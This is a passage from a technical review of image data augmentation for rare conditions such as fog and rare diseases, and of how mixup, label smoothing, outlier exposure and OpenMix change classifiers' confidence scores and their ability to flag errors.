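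Both methods take little effort and leave the labels unchanged, but they also amplify any mistake in the data. A mislabelled foggy image that is drawn ten times as often does ten times the damage. Liao and colleagues note a more basic limit, that extra weight adds no new variation. If all 40 foggy images come from one morning on one road, the network may learn that road rather than fog in general.

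### Transformations and AugMix

Label-preserving transformations, such as small rotations, crops and changes in brightness, change an image without changing its class. They suit conditions that alter a whole image in a simple way, such as a tilted camera or a paler scan. Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and mirroring a "no left turn" sign makes it a "no right turn" sign. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows a bird that appears to belong to a different species after a change of colours.

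A network can also learn the transformation itself and gain nothing more general. Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on one kind of blur failed on other kinds. Their method, AugMix, varies the changes so much that there is no fixed effect to memorise. For each training image, it takes these steps:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. Operations that have a strength, such as rotation, get a random one.
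2. Apply each chain to the original image, and average the three results pixel by pixel with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to one.
3. Average that mixture with the original, using a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

In a formula:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original contributes 40% of the new image and the chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but including the original in the average keeps the new image closer to it.

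AugMix makes two such versions of each image and adds a term to the training loss that rewards similar predictions for all three:

$$\text{loss}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Bigl(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\Bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted probabilities for the original image and its two altered versions, and $M$ is the average of the three. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The loss compares only the prediction for the original image with the label. If an operation changes a bird's apparent species, the extra term in effect gives the altered image a false label, because it pushes the network towards the same answer for two different species.

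Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, and excluded any operation that resembled those corruptions from training. With one network design, standard training gave an average error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations lowered it to 17.0%, and mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%. The full method, with the extra loss term, reached 11.2%. Adding mixup, which blends two different training images, raised the error rate to 13.3%. On ImageNet, AugMix also reduced the error rate on clean images, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

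Later methods have reached better scores on these benchmarks. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained on computer-generated images repainted in other visual styles. Their lowest error rate on CIFAR-10-C was about 6.5%. The repainting made the images less realistic by a standard measure but more useful for training. However, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found no gain in robustness from a method that restyled images so heavily that none stayed close to the original. All the methods that kept some images close to the original improved robustness.

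### Pasted objects and simulated weather

The builder can cut a rare object out of one image and paste it into others. This suits cases such as a sofa on a motorway, where the object and the setting are each easy to photograph but the combination is not. The pasted object can cover something that still has a label, or be the wrong size for its distance. It can also leave a visible seam, which a network can learn to detect instead of the object. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, found such seams when they blended images from two sources with different colours, and had to match the colours object by object.

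Weather affects a whole scene, and its effect depends on distance and light. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), on drone detection, notes that rain streaks drawn over a photograph ignore both and often look obviously artificial. Physical simulation of fog uses an estimate of the distance $d$ to each point in the image. In the standard model,

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the clear image, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog and $\beta$ is its density. Nearby objects keep most of their own colour, and distant ones fade into the colour of the fog.

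Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used this model to add fog to about 270,000 driving photographs from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. They trained detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On simulated fog, the detector trained on fog of one density scored 0.319, compared with 0.264 for the one trained on the clear originals. On 1,140 photographs of real fog, the detector trained on clear photographs scored highest, at 0.065, followed by the one trained on a single density at 0.063 and one trained on a mixture of densities at 0.059.

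Training on simulated fog and then on real fog did not clearly improve on training with real fog alone. A detector trained only on roughly 800 real foggy photographs scored 0.255 on the remaining test images, although part of its advantage over the earlier scores may come from learning that dataset's cameras and roads. Training on simulated fog first lowered the score to between 0.245 and 0.249 at the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A rate ten times higher raised it to between 0.257 and 0.261. Mohamed and Huang chose the higher rate by comparing scores on the test images, but still used the baseline's score at the usual rate, so the gain of at most 0.006 may not be real.

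In 440 comparisons, 22 people judged the newer simulated fog more realistic than an older simulation 93% of the time. But Mohamed and Huang found no significant difference in the results when they used each simulation to train detectors for real fog, so how realistic images look to people is a poor test of their value as training data.

False labels may be part of the problem. Mohamed and Huang kept the original box around every object, even when they simulated a visibility of 50 metres. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through. In such fog, only 0.25% would get through at 100 metres, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image. A car at that distance is no longer visible in the image, but its box remains, and training penalises the detector for missing it. Removing the boxes of objects that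 the simulated fog hides would avoid this.

Shapiro and colleagues compared simulated and real bad weather directly. Their pipeline builds scenes in a driving simulator and uses them to train a network that makes real clear-weather photographs look as if they were taken in fog, rain, snow or at night. They tested the results on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs, with a model that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. The simple edits include blurring and colour changes, and the third row combines them with the pipeline's images.

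| Added to the clear-weather training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 |
| Simple image edits | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 |
| Simple edits and synthetic weather | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 |

The synthetic images helped at night but not in fog. Simple edits alone did about as well in all four conditions, with far less effort. Real images worked best in every condition. Their advantage was largest in snow, where they added 5.6 points and the synthetic images added 0.9. As Shapiro and colleagues point out, real images also add new streets and objects, so realistic weather isn't the only reason for the gap.

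Simulation makes more sense for events that nobody can stage or wait for. Waymo (2026) describes a "world model", a generative model that produces driving scenes that respond to the simulated car's actions. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and outputs both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars also use. Engineers can change the road layout, the behaviour of other road users or the weather, or describe the scene they want in words. Simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a truck facing the wrong way. The model can also convert dashcam video into a simulation of what the car's sensors would have recorded.

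Waymo presents this as a way to prepare and test its driving system, but publishes no measurement of its effect on real driving. Realistic appearance may also be easier to simulate than realistic movement. If the simulated elephant looks perfect but moves like a slow truck, a system could learn the wrong response.

### Generated medical images

In medicine, rare cases are often diseases with few patients, and no simulator can produce their symptoms from physical laws. Researchers therefore train a generative model on the available images and use it to generate more. Many now use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), by Ktena and colleagues, was an early study of generated training data in medicine and covered tissue slides, chest X-rays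 and skin photographs. Another technique, inpainting, uses a model to add a lesion to an existing scan without changing the rest. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) reviews 16 studies that used inpainting to add training data.

A label becomes false if the generator draws the wrong thing. A generated face may look plausible but lack the features that distinguish one syndrome from another, as Liao and colleagues warn. Shapiro and colleagues found that their diffusion model drew cyclists badly when editing simulated driving scenes, so they mostly kept the simulator's version of those regions. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) shows objects that a generator invented while adding rain, fog and darkness to driving scenes. These errors were corrected before training.

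Liao and colleagues ran one of the more informative tests because they measured accuracy on real patients who were not in the training data. They generated faces with a generative adversarial network, an older method that trains one network to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They added as many as 1,727 generated faces to 1,289 real ones and tested on 558 photographs. The accuracy of a network that used only faces rose from 89.2% to 90.2% at best, a gain smaller than the variation between its training runs. The gain was the same with and without the class weights described earlier. A second network, which also used clinical notes, improved from 68.8% to 74.3%.

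The averages again hid the changes in the rare classes. With all the generated faces added, the faces-only network gained 17.5 percentage points on the rarest disorder but lost between 2.3 and 5.7 points on each of the next three. These groups are so small that the gain amounts to about three photographs and each loss to at most two. The results don't establish that generated images help rare disorders in general. The network with clinical notes improved on seven disorders and got worse on three. Its gains may not come from the generated faces alone, because adding the faces also changed the share of training images that had notes. Liao and colleagues also used the 558 test photographs to choose which stage of each training run to keep, which probably makes all the accuracies somewhat too high.

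Studies with diffusion models make stronger claims. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapted a diffusion model to a few rare images in a medical dataset and in a set of photographs of defective magnetic tiles. Mixing the generated images with real ones improved detection of the rare class and worked better than training on generated images alone. Adding too many generated images may also have distorted the training data. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) generates variations from a single image of a rare lesion and reports better detection at low false-alarm rates. These variations can show the same lesion from other angles or in other light, but they contain little information about how such lesions differ between patients. The technique therefore fits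 best when the alternative is having no examples.

### Checking the labels and testing on real cases

Before retraining, an expert should label a random sample of the new images without seeing the intended labels. If the expert's labels match the intended ones for all 100 images in a sample, probably fewer than 3% of the new images are mislabeled. A batch of 1,000 generated foggy images could still contain nearly 30 mislabeled ones, which is a lot compared with 40 real foggy images.

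The test set needs similar care, because a classifier can score well on synthetic images by learning features of the simulator. Mohamed and Huang's detectors scored much better on simulated fog but no better on real fog. *FlyAwareV2* has this weakness at night, since its night-time test images are edited daytime photographs. The same problem arises when the same artificial effect is applied to training and test images, even if the underlying photographs are real. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) addresses this by training a second classifier without the zoom and brightness changes used in the test. It bases its conclusions about robustness on that classifier, although the first one did better on unaltered images.

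All pictures of one patient, or of one stretch of road, should go either to training or to testing. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising the patient or the road. Generated images can also leak test cases into the training data if the generator was trained on those cases. Liao and colleagues found no copies of test photographs among their generated faces, but they note that this does not prove the generator never trained on those patients.

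A set of only 40 foggy images is hard to divide between training and testing. If the builder trains on 20 and tests on the other 20, a drop from eight errors to four could be luck. It is usually better to put the first real examples in the test set, because without them nobody can tell whether the other methods worked.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

AugMix is partial evidence that training on varied changes to images can protect a model against other changes that nobody chose in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the 15 test corruptions out of training, and the error rate on CIFAR-10-C still fell for every one of them. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the error on images with simulated fog by about a tenth without any fog in training.

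But all of those were synthetic corruptions, and the benefit carries over poorly to shifts in real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better classifier tends to do better on every test. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard classifier's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and defined effective robustness as the amount by which a classifier beats that prediction:

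$$\rho = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

For example, if classifiers with 80% accuracy on ordinary images usually get 68% on the shifted ones, one of them that gets 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by following the procedure for the original ImageNet test set, and found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two. Many classifiers that were robust to noise and blur had no advantage on the new photographs.

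Training on larger and more diverse data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. The best such classifier reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, had no effective robustness. Augmentation did help with one natural shift. AugMix combined with DeepAugment, a related method, gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and other renditions. This is probably because both methods alter textures and colours, which also differ between drawings and photographs.

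In a more recent study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. They tested models that label every pixel of a driving scene, and found a correlation of 0.76 between average performance on synthetic corruptions and performance on the real bad weather in ACDC. They conclude that researchers do not need to photograph real conditions. However, they compared raw performance, so some of the correlation may arise because better models do better on both tests, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. The correlation also varied widely by condition, from 0.87 for snow to 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for night, which was simulated by changing the brightness. Even a high correlation would support using synthetic corruptions to compare models, but not necessarily to train them.

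The fog experiments suggest that anticipating a rare case is often not the main difficulty. Mohamed and Huang knew that fog was the problem and simulated it on a very large scale with a physical model. They gained nothing on real fog until they trained on real examples, and even then they gained little. For the hypothetical classifier with 16 errors in 40 foggy images, simple image edits or AugMix are worth trying first because they take little effort. After that, a few hundred real foggy photographs would probably help more than a large simulated set. Until the builder has them, the classifier will keep misclassifying some foggy images, and the system will depend on the classifier's confidence scores to catch those errors.

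## How augmentation changes the confidence score

Retraining a classifier on augmented images changes its confidence scores and can make errors harder to find, even when accuracy and calibration improve. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images. Mixup raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.7% and improved calibration. But a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 86% of the time, down from 90% with ordinary training.

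Unlike flips and crops, mixup alters the label as well as the image, and much of the trouble comes from that.

### Three ways to soften a label

An ordinary training label is hard, which means that it gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. Label smoothing does this without touching the image. With $K$ classes and a strength $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ becomes

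$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing sets the target for the correct class to 0.91 and for each of the others to 0.01. It adds no new images, so it isn't strictly an augmentation, but many training recipes combine it with mixup, and it shows the effect of soft labels on their own.

Mixup takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and averages both the pixels and the labels:

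$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The share $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a $\text{Beta}(a,a)$ distribution. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a cat image blended with a dog image gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". When $a = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely, and the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ averages 0.75.

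CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it over the same part of another. It weights the labels by area, so a cat photograph with 30% covered by part of a dog photograph is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Each part of the picture stays sharp, whereas mixup blends the two images like a double exposure.

### How soft labels lower confidence

Suppose a ten-class network already gives a training image's correct class a probability of 0.99. For the usual training loss, the gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. With a hard label, the gradient on the correct class is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so training raises that logit, and it keeps doing so however close the probability gets to 1. With label smoothing and a target of 0.91, the gradient is 0.99 − 0.91 = +0.08, so training lowers the logit until the probability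 reaches 0.91, where the correct logit is about 4.5 above the others.

No training example had a target above 0.91, so the network's confidence rarely exceeds that value. The network uses the same weights for every new image, so average confidence falls for both right and wrong answers.

Training with soft labels can improve calibration and still make confidence less useful for flagging wrong answers. In a made-up example, a network with 90% accuracy has an average confidence of 0.99 on its right answers and 0.93 on its wrong ones. Its overall average is 0.984, well above its accuracy. After retraining with soft labels, the averages are 0.90 and 0.88, and the overall average of 0.898 almost matches the accuracy. But the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.02.

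A narrower gap between confidence scores doesn't necessarily change their ranking. If the network learned the smoothed version of the true probabilities exactly, 0.99 would become 0.901 and 0.60 would become 0.55, and a threshold set between them would work as well as before. Smoothing makes errors harder to find only if it moves some correct predictions below incorrect ones that they used to outrank.

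### Mixup and ensembles

Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) found that mixup improved the calibration of single networks, which tend to be overconfident. Ensembles were also known to improve calibration. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) tested mixup with three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup raised the accuracy of all three but made their calibration worse.

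The reason is that averaging predictions also lowers confidence. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and another gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. Their own top probabilities average 0.75, but the ensemble's top probability is only 0.55. For $M$ networks, the ensemble can never exceed the members' average:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

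If an ensemble's members are overconfident, the drop in confidence from averaging their predictions brings confidence closer to accuracy. If mixup has already made them underconfident, the drop takes confidence further below accuracy, which usually rises with ensembling. Wen and colleagues found that a mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single mixup network on CIFAR-100. Strong label smoothing similarly worsened the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10.

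Their correction applies mixup only to the classes that need it. After each pass through the training data, they compare each class's average confidence with its accuracy on validation images. They apply mixup to a class in the next pass only if its confidence is at least as high as its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the method applied mixup to cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, in more than 80% of the passes, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

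On ImageNet, an ensemble had an accuracy of 77.0% and an ECE of 2.0% without mixup, 77.5% and 2.1% with mixup, and 77.4% and 1.5% with the corrected version. The conflict was therefore slight on ImageNet, although the correction still helped. It was larger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the correction cut one ensemble's ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

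AugMix, which leaves labels unchanged, did not have this conflict. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble trained with AugMix had an ECE of 2.96%. Adding mixup raised it to 4.19%, while adding corrected mixup instead lowered it to 2.35%. But on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, even ordinary mixup reduced the AugMix ensemble's ECE, from 7.1% to 4.8%. Networks become overconfident as images get worse, so a tendency toward underconfidence partly offsets this. A developer who expects shifted inputs may reasonably accept somewhat worse calibration on ordinary ones.

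These figures all measure accuracy and ECE. The correction might also help flag unreliable predictions, since it lowers confidence in the classes where errors are most common, but a better ECE does not show that it helps.

### Better calibration, worse flags

Zhu and colleagues tested the ranking directly, extending their 2022 conference paper. The table shows their results for the 110-layer network, averaged over three training runs.

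| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 0.0095 | 0.849 | 0.0891 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 0.0163 | 0.846 | 0.0874 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 0.0259 | 0.824 | 0.1106 |

Label smoothing made both measures worse on both datasets with all three network designs in the study. Mixup's effects were less consistent. On CIFAR-10 it clearly hurt the ranking with two of the designs, but with the third the difference was within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 the loss in AUROC was small with all three designs, and AURC improved slightly with two of them because the networks made fewer errors.

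Mixup does better on another of their measures. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 also accepts 43.3% of the errors from the ordinary 110-layer network and 40.7% of those from the mixup network. Mixup also lowered the share of accepted errors in the other two network designs. Its damage is therefore concentrated among the most confident answers, which matter most to a system that accepts only a small share of its predictions. A system meant to answer nearly everything might still do better with mixup.

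Good calibration and poor ranking can coexist because calibration concerns averages. Zhu and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the expected excess loss of a set of probabilities:

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Grouping loss is the loss from giving the same confidence to predictions with different chances of being right. Suppose half the predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right 99% of the time and the other half 91% of the time. Together they are right 95% of the time, so the calibration loss is zero, but no confidence threshold can separate the two halves. ECE does not measure grouping loss. Focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, reduced one CIFAR-100 network's ECE from 8.00% to 1.35% but raised its AURC from 0.066 to 0.070.

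### Why label smoothing disturbs the ranking

Zhu's experiments showed the damage on small photographs but did not fully explain it. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, repeated the test on ImageNet and on street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They trained from scratch, changed only $\alpha$, and left out mixup and CutMix so that no other method altered the labels. Stronger smoothing did more damage. The smoothed networks sometimes had a slightly lower error rate when they answered everything, but to keep selective risk at 1% on ImageNet they had to abstain on almost every image. In one street scene, a smoothed network and an ordinary one both mistook part of the pavement for road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident about that area while the ordinary one was unsure.

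The explanation compares the gradients with and without smoothing. For the top logit $z_{\max}$, the difference is

$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}})}{\partial z_{\max}} = \alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true chance that the prediction is wrong. Smoothing adds the term $-\alpha/K$ to every logit's gradient, and the softmax ignores a change that is the same for all classes. The first term is the one that matters, and it pushes the top logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be right.

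When two predictions have the same MSP and $\alpha = 0.1$, the safer one can end up with the lower score. Suppose the first has a 5% chance of being wrong and the second has a 60% chance, perhaps because the network has fitted that kind of image badly. The top logit is pushed down by 0.095 in the first prediction but by only 0.04 in the second. If the 60% belongs to a single rival class, that class's logit is pushed down by 0.06, so the wrong answer's lead grows.

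This argument concerns gradients during training, but the flag operates on new images, so Xia and colleagues tested the argument on held-out data. In a smoothed ResNet-50, wrong answers had higher top logits than right answers with the same MSP. In the ordinary network, the two groups had about the same top logits. The researchers also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, assuming that networks trained on photographs would fit sketches badly. For each network, they accepted the 9,088 predictions (10%) with the highest confidence.

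| Training | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Errors on sketches grew much faster than errors on photographs, as expected from the explanation. A system that uses a smoothed network would therefore tend to miss errors in unfamiliar conditions, where flagging them matters most.

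The repair is logit normalisation, which *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* had already tested on many pretrained networks. It needs no retraining. The system subtracts the average logit $\bar{z}$ from each logit, divides by the overall size of the logits, and uses the largest result as the confidence score:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \bar{z})}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar{z}|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

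The builder picks $p$ by trying several values on validation data. The normalised score can use information that the MSP discards. For example, if the average is not subtracted first, adding 5 to each of the logits 4, 2 and 1 leaves the MSP at 0.84 but lowers the normalised score from 0.87 to 0.70 with $p = 2$. High top logits are a sign of error in a smoothed network, so lowering the scores of those predictions restores much of the ranking. Subtracting the average would cancel the equal shift in this example, but Xia and colleagues say that the averages were close to zero in their networks and that a few large logits dominate both scores.

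Logit normalisation did little for networks trained with hard labels, so it is useful to know whether a pretrained network was trained with label smoothing. The documentation may omit this, because label smoothing is so routine on ImageNet that some papers don't mention it. Xia's group found label smoothing in the training recipes of many accurate public networks whose confidence scores had ranked their errors surprisingly badly in earlier comparisons.

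### Recent results

In a newer study, Li and colleagues compare augmentations on CIFAR-100 using DS-AURC, a joint measure that also counts accepted OOD inputs as errors. The figures below use the MSP alone, and a lower DS-AURC is better. RegMixup trains on both the original and the mixed images.

| Training | Accuracy | DS-AURC, near OOD | DS-AURC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 0.202 | 0.368 |
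| Mixup | 78.5% | 0.199 | 0.358 |
| RegMixup | 79.4% | 0.184 | 0.399 |
| CutMix | 77.8% | 0.258 | 0.427 |
| AugMix | 77.0% | 0.212 | 0.342 |

CutMix gained half a point of accuracy but had the worst DS-AURC in both columns. A second score, based on the distance to the nearest training examples, recovered some of the loss. With that score, CutMix reached 0.312 on the far mixture, about the same as the best result for ordinary training, but still trailed on the near mixture. Mixup was slightly better than ordinary training throughout, which fits its mild effect on CIFAR-100 in Zhu's table. AugMix, which keeps the labels hard, did worse on near inputs and better on far ones, so hard labels do not guarantee a better score either.

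Results on medical images are more favourable to augmentation, but they use different measures. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, fine-tuned two pretrained networks on skin photographs and applied each of four augmentations to a random part of the training data. All four lowered ECE on both networks. On the smaller network, ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.018 with TrivialAugment, which applies one random transformation to each image, and to 0.025 with mixup. On the larger network, mixup lowered it only from 0.0207 to 0.0198.

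May and colleagues conclude that this makes diagnosis safer, but the results don't support a claim that strong. Benign images outnumber melanomas by about 55 to 1 in their data, so a useless program that assigned every patient the same 1.8% chance of melanoma would also have an ECE near zero. Their other measure, AUC, shows how well a network ranks melanomas above benign images, not how well it ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. Mixup reduced AUC on both networks, from 0.884 to 0.870 on the larger one, but a tenth of the dataset contains only about 60 melanomas, so such differences may be due to chance.

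Adversarial training, another form of augmentation, trains the network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), compares many such methods under the same conditions. It finds that several classify more attacked images correctly but produce confidence scores that are worse at ranking the remaining errors below correct predictions. An attack that still succeeds is then more likely to pass the confidence threshold.

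In their alternative, evidential adversarial training, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. The attack searches for the small change to the image that moves the logarithms of these parameters furthest. Training penalises that movement, as well as wrong answers on the clean image, to make both the answer and the evidence behind it harder to shift. Sournac and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and error ranking than earlier methods. They also acknowledge theoretical work showing that such evidence may not measure uncertainty faithfully, although it often ranks predictions well.

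Most of the experiments in this section used networks trained from scratch, while many builders now fine-tune large pretrained ones. The melanoma study used fine-tuning, but it did not measure how well the scores could be used to detect errors. The results above are therefore a reason to test an augmentation on a pretrained model, but they don't show what effect it will have.

### Outlier exposure and OpenMix

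Outlier exposure adds images that belong to none of the trained classes and teaches the network to be unsure about them. Hein and colleagues did much the same with noise. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f(x), y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\text{KL}(U\,\|\,f(\tilde{x}))\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled images. In the second, $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier, $U$ gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. A digit classifier would learn to assign each digit a probability of 0.1 when given a picture of a dog.

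This works very well against OOD inputs, but finding errors is a different problem. If the probabilities were known, the best way to catch errors would be to reject inputs whose most likely class isn't likely enough, while the best way to catch OOD inputs would be to reject those much more typical of the outliers than of the training data. If two classes form two humps along a line, errors occur mostly between the humps, where the classes overlap. OOD inputs may also lie beyond the humps on either side, where one class is far more likely and the MSP is high. Training a network to separate everything inside the humps from everything outside them does little to preserve differences within the humps.

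Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, found that outlier exposure packed each class more tightly inside the network, relative to the distances between classes. This helps separate outliers but puts misclassified images closer to correctly classified ones. Outlier exposure also lowered confidence on correct predictions. On CIFAR-100, AUROC for detecting errors fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across all three network designs. On CIFAR-10, the drop was negligible for two of them.

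OpenMix adds a "reject" class and blends each outlier with a training image, as in mixup. A blend of 60% ship and 40% outlier gets a target of 0.6 for "ship" and 0.4 for "reject". The confidence removed from "ship" therefore goes to the reject class rather than to the other original classes. The blends are also closer than unblended outliers to the images that the network is likely to misclassify. At test time, the system ignores the reject class when choosing an answer and uses the highest probability among the original classes as its confidence score.

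The next table compares these methods on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. One acceptance column shows the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones. The other shows the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | Errors accepted | OOD images accepted |
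|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9% | 0.931 | 30% | 41% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.931 | 39% | 3% |
| OpenMix | 97.2% | 0.948 | 22% | 17% |
| Flat-minima training | 96.6% | 0.957 | 25% | 27% |

OpenMix did better than ordinary training in every column, but outlier exposure was far better at detecting OOD images. OpenMix's reject class and its blending of images with outliers both appear to be necessary. On the 110-layer network, the reject class alone left AURC unchanged at about 0.0095. Blending alone, with the outlier's share of the label spread evenly over the trained classes, worsened it to 0.0124. Together they improved it to 0.0063. OpenMix also helped on the most severely corrupted images, where AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.804. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were a hundred times rarer than others, it raised accuracy from 79.0% to 83.6% and AUROC from 0.845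 to 0.872.

Flat-minima training, in the last row, changes how the network learns without changing the data. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss. Zhu and colleagues reason that correct answers in such a network must have a comfortable margin, or a small change to the weights would turn some of them into errors. The method combines sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst small change to the weights, with averaging the weights from late in training. Adding OpenMix reduced the share of accepted errors further, from 25% to 19%.

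Flat minima don't cancel the effect of soft labels, though. Xia's image transformer was also trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, but label smoothing still worsened its ranking of predictions by confidence.

### Different augmentations within an ensemble

Augmentation could still help ensembles, despite the conflict with mixup. Wen's group applied the same mixup to every member, but a builder could instead train one member on blurred images, another on images with altered colours and a third on noisy ones. The members should then be less likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging should correct more of them, and disagreement should be a better sign of error. On a blurred photograph, for example, the member trained on blur may outweigh the others in the average or at least disagree with them.

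The good results for AugMix ensembles support part of this argument, since AugMix gives each member a different random stream of altered images with unchanged labels. But by the inequality given earlier, greater disagreement also lowers the top probability of the averaged prediction, which could make an ensemble underconfident if its confidence is already low. A member trained on an unsuitable augmentation may also be worse than the rest. The fair comparison is with an ensemble of the same size whose members all use the best single augmentation.

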